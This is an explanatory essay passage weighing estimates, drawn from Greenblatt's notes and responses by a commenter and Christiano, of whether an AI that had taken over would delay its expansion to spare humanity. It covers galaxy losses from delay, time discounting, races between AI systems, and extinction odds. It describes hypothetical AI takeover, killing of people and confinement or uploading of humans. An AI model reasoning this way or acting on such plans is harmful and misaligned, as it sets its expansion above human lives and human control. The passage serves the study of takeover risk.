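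Armstrong and Sandberg's figures show why a delay could be so cheap. They calculate that probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion galaxies, the furthest of them now 13.3 billion light years away. The universe is expanding, so each year of delay puts a few more places out of reach. The edge of the reachable region moves in by about one light year, and the loss is roughly

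3 × (1 / 13.3 billion) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the total, or about one galaxy a year.

Greenblatt's estimate of a one-month delay may be too low. Suppose an AI stops expanding on Earth at 1,000 TW, instead of 10,000 TW, before it moves into space. Using 1,000 TW would warm the planet by only about 0.6 °C, though the AI would also have to keep its panels and mines off farmland. It would leave with a tenth of the industry and need 3.3 doublings to catch up. That would take more than three years at one doubling a year, and close to a month only if industry doubled every couple of weeks. Greenblatt's main point still holds, because even a three-year delay would lose less than a billionth of the reachable galaxies.

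This argument holds only if the AI is patient. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value it expected by about one part in 1,200. That is roughly 40 million times the reduction from lost galaxies alone, and a slight concern for people wouldn't be enough to make the AI accept it.

Competition has a similar effect. If two equally matched AI systems each double their industry every year, one that pauses for a year ends up with half as much industry as the other. Greenblatt lists such a race among the cases where an AI's slight concern for people would not be enough to protect them. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, has called conflict between AI systems the most likely reason that people would die after a takeover. The rivals could agree to spare the Earth and give up almost nothing, but each would have to trust the other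 to keep the agreement.

Even a patient AI without rivals might not delay its expansion to spare people. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses, and thinks it would slow its expansion to save everyone. But 8 billion lives would then be worth only 8 million stars. If a typical galaxy has as many stars as the Milky Way, about 250 billion, the AI would accept a delay of only about 17 minutes. An AI that adds up points this way would consider the total amount it loses, and even a billionth of the universe is an enormous amount. To spare people, it would have to set aside a share of its resources for them, or value their lives much more highly.

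The disagreement about whether an AI would care about people at all is harder to settle. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least slight concern at about 85%. That concern might come from training, or from the AI expecting other civilisations to reward it for keeping people alive. A trillionth of the world's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano has argued that people spend far more than that on things like protecting the environment, and that an AI's preferences are likely to be messy enough to include something similar. The commenter on Greenblatt's notes puts the chance of concern at no more than 10 to 15%, because if training failed, any preference about humans that the AI still had would probably be for some distorted version of them.

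Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. He puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion alone at 15%. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. Nobody can measure how much a future AI would care about people, and the commenter shares many of Greenblatt's intuitions but arrives at very different odds.

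An AI could also keep people alive without preserving the Earth. Greenblatt points out that an AI with very little concern for people might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping them alive in a shelter. It might even scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. He expects preserving the Earth would use more than either option, though probably still less than a billionth.

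All of these estimates assume that the AI systems in charge can act on what they want. If competition drove the growth instead, as in Critch's production web or Landry's theory, their concern for people would help only if they also had enough control to stop the growth.
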